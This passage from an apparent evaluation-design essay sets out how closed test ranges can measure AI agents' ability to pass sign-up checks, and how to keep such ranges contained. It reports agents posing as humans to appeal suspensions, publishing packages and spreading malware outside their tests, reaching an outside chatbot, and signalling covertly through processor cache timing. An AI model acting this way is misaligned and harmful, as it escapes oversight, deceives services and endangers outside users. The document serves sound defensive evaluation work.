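Avoiding real services also makes results easier to repeat. *Towards Network Containment in Malware Analysis Systems* (Graziano, Leita and Balzarotti) points out that outside machines affect what malware does, but researchers don't control the state of those machines. *Safe and Automated Live Malware Experimentation on Public Testbeds* (Alwabel, Shi and colleagues, 2014) proposed combining detailed imitation with automatic containment so that even novices could safely run live malware on shared test networks.

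Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* describes an "offline world" of stored web material that OpenAI's agents can use without touching live websites. A stored page can display a sign-up form, but it can't send a verification code or open an account, so a builder who wants sign-up barriers has to add services that do.

### Six ways to build the barriers

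| Design | What it preserves | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Local copy of a service and its sign-up pages | The steps, and their order | The company's private detection systems |
| Calibrated barrier with a set failure rate | How often agents fail, and what they do next | Failures caused by the agent's own conduct |
| Staff playing the verification desk | Human judgement, follow-up questions and appeals | Speed, consistency and scale |
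| Payment test mode with a fixed budget | The need to decide what to spend money on | The bank's real fraud checks |
| Real service whose owner has consented | The real check | Repeatability, and evidence about owners who refused |
| Separate measurement of each check | Up-to-date rates for each check | How far failures on different checks overlap |

A local copy of the service is the natural starting point, because chat servers and code-hosting software can run on a private network. The private edition may not include the public sign-up pages, as with GitHub's version for organisations, in which case the range's builders have to write them.

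**Calibrated barriers** can count the same failure twice. An agent that has to solve a real puzzle already fails some of the time through its own mistakes, so adding a random refusal makes sense only if it represents something else, such as a background score. The wording of the error message also affects what the agent does next. An agent that reads "this number is already in use" will look for another number, but after "something went wrong" it may try the same number again.

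**Staff** are most useful for identity checks, where no measured pass rate exists. They can ask for a clearer photo or become suspicious of a story that changes. But 350 runs with two applications each, at five minutes per application, would take them about 58 hours. They will also be too suspicious if they know every applicant is an agent, so the researchers should mix in applications from volunteers. All the documents should be fictional.

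Payment providers commonly offer developers a **test mode**, in which special card numbers trigger an approval or refusal without moving money. These modes usually run on the provider's own servers, so a closed range needs a local imitation. The special numbers are public, and an agent may enter one because it suspects a test, as Claude Mythos 5 did on a real payment page. The imitation should therefore accept only a researcher-issued card with a fixed balance. At the average US price of $0.26, a $10 card would buy 38 phone codes, so the agent could afford several failures before the money ran out.

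A service owner who consents can let researchers test agents on the real check, perhaps on a separate copy of the sign-up page, and count the failed attempts that researchers normally can't see. Consent has to cover everyone the agent might affect, including the phone company and other users. The owners most confident in their checks may be the most willing to take part, which would make agents' pass rates look too low.

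Ousat and colleagues came close to **separate measurement** when they put real commercial checks on their own web pages. Researchers can multiply the pass rates from such tests by the success rate from a range with ready-made accounts, but they also need to know whether the same agents fail each check. If an agent passes each of two checks half of the time, it could pass both anywhere from 0% to 50% of the time. Multiplying gives 25%, which assumes that the two results are unrelated.

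Most of these designs work better together. A local copy can supply the pages, separate measurements the failure rates, and staff the appeals.

### A chat service with four checks

Suppose a team wants to know how often an agent with no accounts can join a chat service and get an instruction to a second agent within 24 hours. The second agent already has an account, so only the first has to sign up. The range simulates a chat server, two mail providers, a phone company and a card issuer. The first agent starts with a $10 card, and the only connection out of the range goes to its model.

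The agent meets four checks in order.

1. **Email.** It opens a mailbox with one of the simulated providers and confirms the address. The chat service refuses some addresses, as PyPI does with disposable ones.
2. **Puzzle.** It completes a CAPTCHA page that lets through a set share of attempts.
3. **Phone.** It pays for a simulated number and enters the code, if one arrives.
4. **Payment.** The service charges one dollar to its card, and the simulated issuer approves or declines.

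The simulated service continues its checks after an account opens. It allows 5,000 requests an hour, the limit on the GitHub account that agents shared in AISI's July test, according to Herald Business' *AI agents met on the real internet* (2026). One of those agents told the others to conserve the allowance. The simulated service also suspends a set share of accounts each day and has an appeal form. The form is needed because an agent in the July test posed as a human to appeal against GitHub's suspensions, and a range without one could not reveal such behaviour.

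**Choosing the failure rates.** The evidence is too weak to support a single rate for each check, so the team uses a strict, a middle and a lenient rate. For puzzles, the strict rate comes from the lowest score in Roundtable's test and the lenient rate from the highest score in Song and colleagues' test. The strict and lenient rates for phone codes come from the University of Cambridge's test purchases. The team invented the rates for email and payment because no measurements exist. Each middle rate is roughly halfway between the other two.

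| Check | Strict | Middle | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Puzzle | 28% | 60% | 90% |
| Phone | 21% | 55% | 90% |
| Payment, with a working card | 60% | 80% | 95% |
| All four, one attempt each | 2% | 18% | 69% |

Before the runs begin, a program draws the outcome of every possible attempt and saves the list. In run 17, for instance, the first two phone numbers fail and the third works, whichever model is taking the test. This makes comparisons between models fairer and lets other researchers repeat the runs.

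The range records the time, cost and result of each attempt, and any reason shown for a refusal. It separately records which agents never looked for the sign-up page, declined to fill it in or gave up after a failure. Herald Business reports that GPT-5.6 Sol got past CAPTCHAs four times in July. That figure would be more informative with a count of its failures.

**Reporting a span.** Suppose the agent delivers the instruction 90% of the time in separate runs with a ready-made account. Multiplying that rate by the chance of passing all four checks gives the expected results below. The second row assumes that the agent keeps its progress after a failure and that its attempts are independent.

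| Attempts allowed per check | Strict | Middle | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 2% | 17% | 62% |
| Three | 23% | 74% | 90% |
| No checks in the range | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The team would report that the agent gets a channel 2–62% of the time with one attempt per check and 23–90% with three, compared with 90% with no checks. These spans are wide, but a single figure of 17% would not show how much the result depends on the assumptions. A permanent block, for instance on the agent's network address, would move the three-attempt results closer to those for one attempt.

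The team can also vary one check at a time to find which one most needs better data. With the others at their middle rates and one attempt each, changing the phone rate from strict to lenient moves the result from 6% to 27%. Changing the payment rate moves it only from 12% to 20%. Better data on phone checks would therefore narrow the span of results more than better data on payment checks.

Although multiplication can produce all of these figures, the team should still run the full range, because a real agent might give up after one refusal, spend its $10 badly or find a way to the second agent that nobody planned. If 100 runs with the middle rates and three attempts gave 40% instead of 74%, the gap would be far larger than sampling error, and the logs could show which of these had happened. The $10 card is also an assumption. Without it, the agent can't pay and so can't use this service,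 and the team should report that case separately.

### Keeping the range closed

A simulated sign-up page protects outsiders only if agents can't leave the range. After the incidents of July 2026, AISI and Anthropic both changed how they contain agents during tests.

AISI committed to three changes. Its staff must now justify internet access for each evaluation. Fine-grained controls limit what an agent can reach, which AISI already used in its other evaluations but not in its cyber ranges. New live monitoring of each run can block out-of-scope actions. AISI also wants evaluators to limit in advance what an agent could do if it misbehaves, and to check that each task can be solved by the intended route. By 1 October, AISI had made the three changes and could resume most of its evaluations.

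Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to several practices:

- The test environment has no internet access by default, and the evaluators verify this before every evaluation.
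- Before the main runs, the model itself looks for weaknesses in the environment and tries to escape, under close human supervision.
- The evaluators confirm that the challenge is solvable.
- The prompt states which targets and actions are in scope.
- A live monitor alerts a person and ends the run if the agent goes out of scope.

If a test of an unreleased model needs the internet, Anthropic and the evaluator will first work out whether they can reliably detect and stop an agent that exceeds its scope. Anthropic has also added a misconfigured challenge with no permitted solution to its own tests, to see what models do when they can't succeed legitimately.

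A strict sign-up barrier can make a task unsolvable in some runs, and both organisations found that agents facing unsolvable tasks are more likely to go out of bounds. The range therefore needs another permitted route, or a clear way for the agent to report that it is stuck and stop.

The rules on scope are harder to write. Anthropic wants boundaries phrased as instructions ("You should not access the internet") because a claim such as "You do not have internet access" may turn out to be false. But if the prompt also tells the agent whether it may invent an identity, the test can't show what the agent would have decided by itself. One compromise is to state the network boundary firmly and give no rules for the simulated sign-up page, where nobody can get hurt.

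A range meant to be closed can still give agents a way onto the internet through its supporting services. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that in late September, OpenAI found that an agent in a supposedly closed training environment had reached an outside chatbot. The company had kept some connections to services for logging, authentication and performance data. When it had other agents attack its environments, they found flaws in almost all of these services that gave them limited internet access. Simulated mail and phone services don't need outside connections, so adding them to a range should be safer than linking it to real ones, though the builders still have to test them.

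According to Engadget, OpenAI's test agents also communicated by changing data in a processor's cache and timing how long it took to load. No sign-up barrier could have stopped this. A range that counts only messages on its chat server would miss such a channel, so its agents might seem unable to communicate when they were already doing so.

In November, the Australian government published its own guidance, *Securing AI testing environments*. It recommends using short-lived login details that operators can quickly revoke and rehearsing the emergency shutdown. It also cautions against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards, so a range should have a closed network even if agents are told to stay off the internet.

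### Objections to imitation barriers

Any measured failure rate goes out of date, perhaps before the range opens, because services change their checks and new models get better at passing them. Detailed logs reduce this problem by letting researchers recalculate old results with new rates. If a later study put the middle pass rate for phone codes at 80% instead of 55%, the one-attempt result above would rise from 17% to 24% without new runs. But recalculation can't show how agents would have behaved under the new conditions, so researchers need to rerun the main experiments from time to time. An outdated failure rate is more dangerous when it is too high, because it makes agents look safer than they are. Reports should therefore always show the result with no checks beside the result that uses the measured rate.

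Real services adapt, whereas a copy applies the same rules until someone changes them. PyPI, for example, blocked whole email domains after spam campaigns. A range can imitate some of this, for instance by barring a mail provider after ten new accounts in an hour, or by having staff play an abuse team that can change the rules. It can't reproduce a detection system whose owner keeps it secret. This gap matters less for an agent's first account than for its fiftieth, because services often adapt only after a pattern appears.

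The argument for live access is that only the real internet has real barriers, but outsiders bear the risk, as they did when Mythos 5 published its package on PyPI. Herald Business reports that malware from the agents in AISI's test also ran in at least 53 GitHub repositories, although AISI found no evidence that this caused harm. Neither incident produced a usable pass rate, so live access created a lot of risk and measured little. Anthropic has called for a broader discussion of how to weigh the realism of internet access against its dangers. For sign-up checks, tests on services whose owners consent could provide most of the realism at much lower risk, though a single permitted message was enough to get the malware farm onto a blocklist.

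### What a range report should state

AISI's report on its Zero Energy range is a good model for openness about missing defences. According to Help Net Security, it discloses that one Windows protection was switched off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and that the machines lacked recent security updates. It also admits that a router fault gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. A report on command channels should be as specific about its barriers:

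- which sign-up barriers the range omits, mocks, calibrates or leaves live
- the pass rate of each one, where the figure came from and when
- how many attempts the agent gets, and whether a failure is permanent
- what the agent starts with, including accounts, money and time
- which routes to a channel exist in the range, and which known ones are missing
- what can happen to an account after sign-up, such as rate limits, suspension and appeals
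- how many agents never tried, refused, failed, gave up or succeeded
- the result with no barriers, with strict ones and with lenient ones
- any connection to the outside, and how the builders tested it
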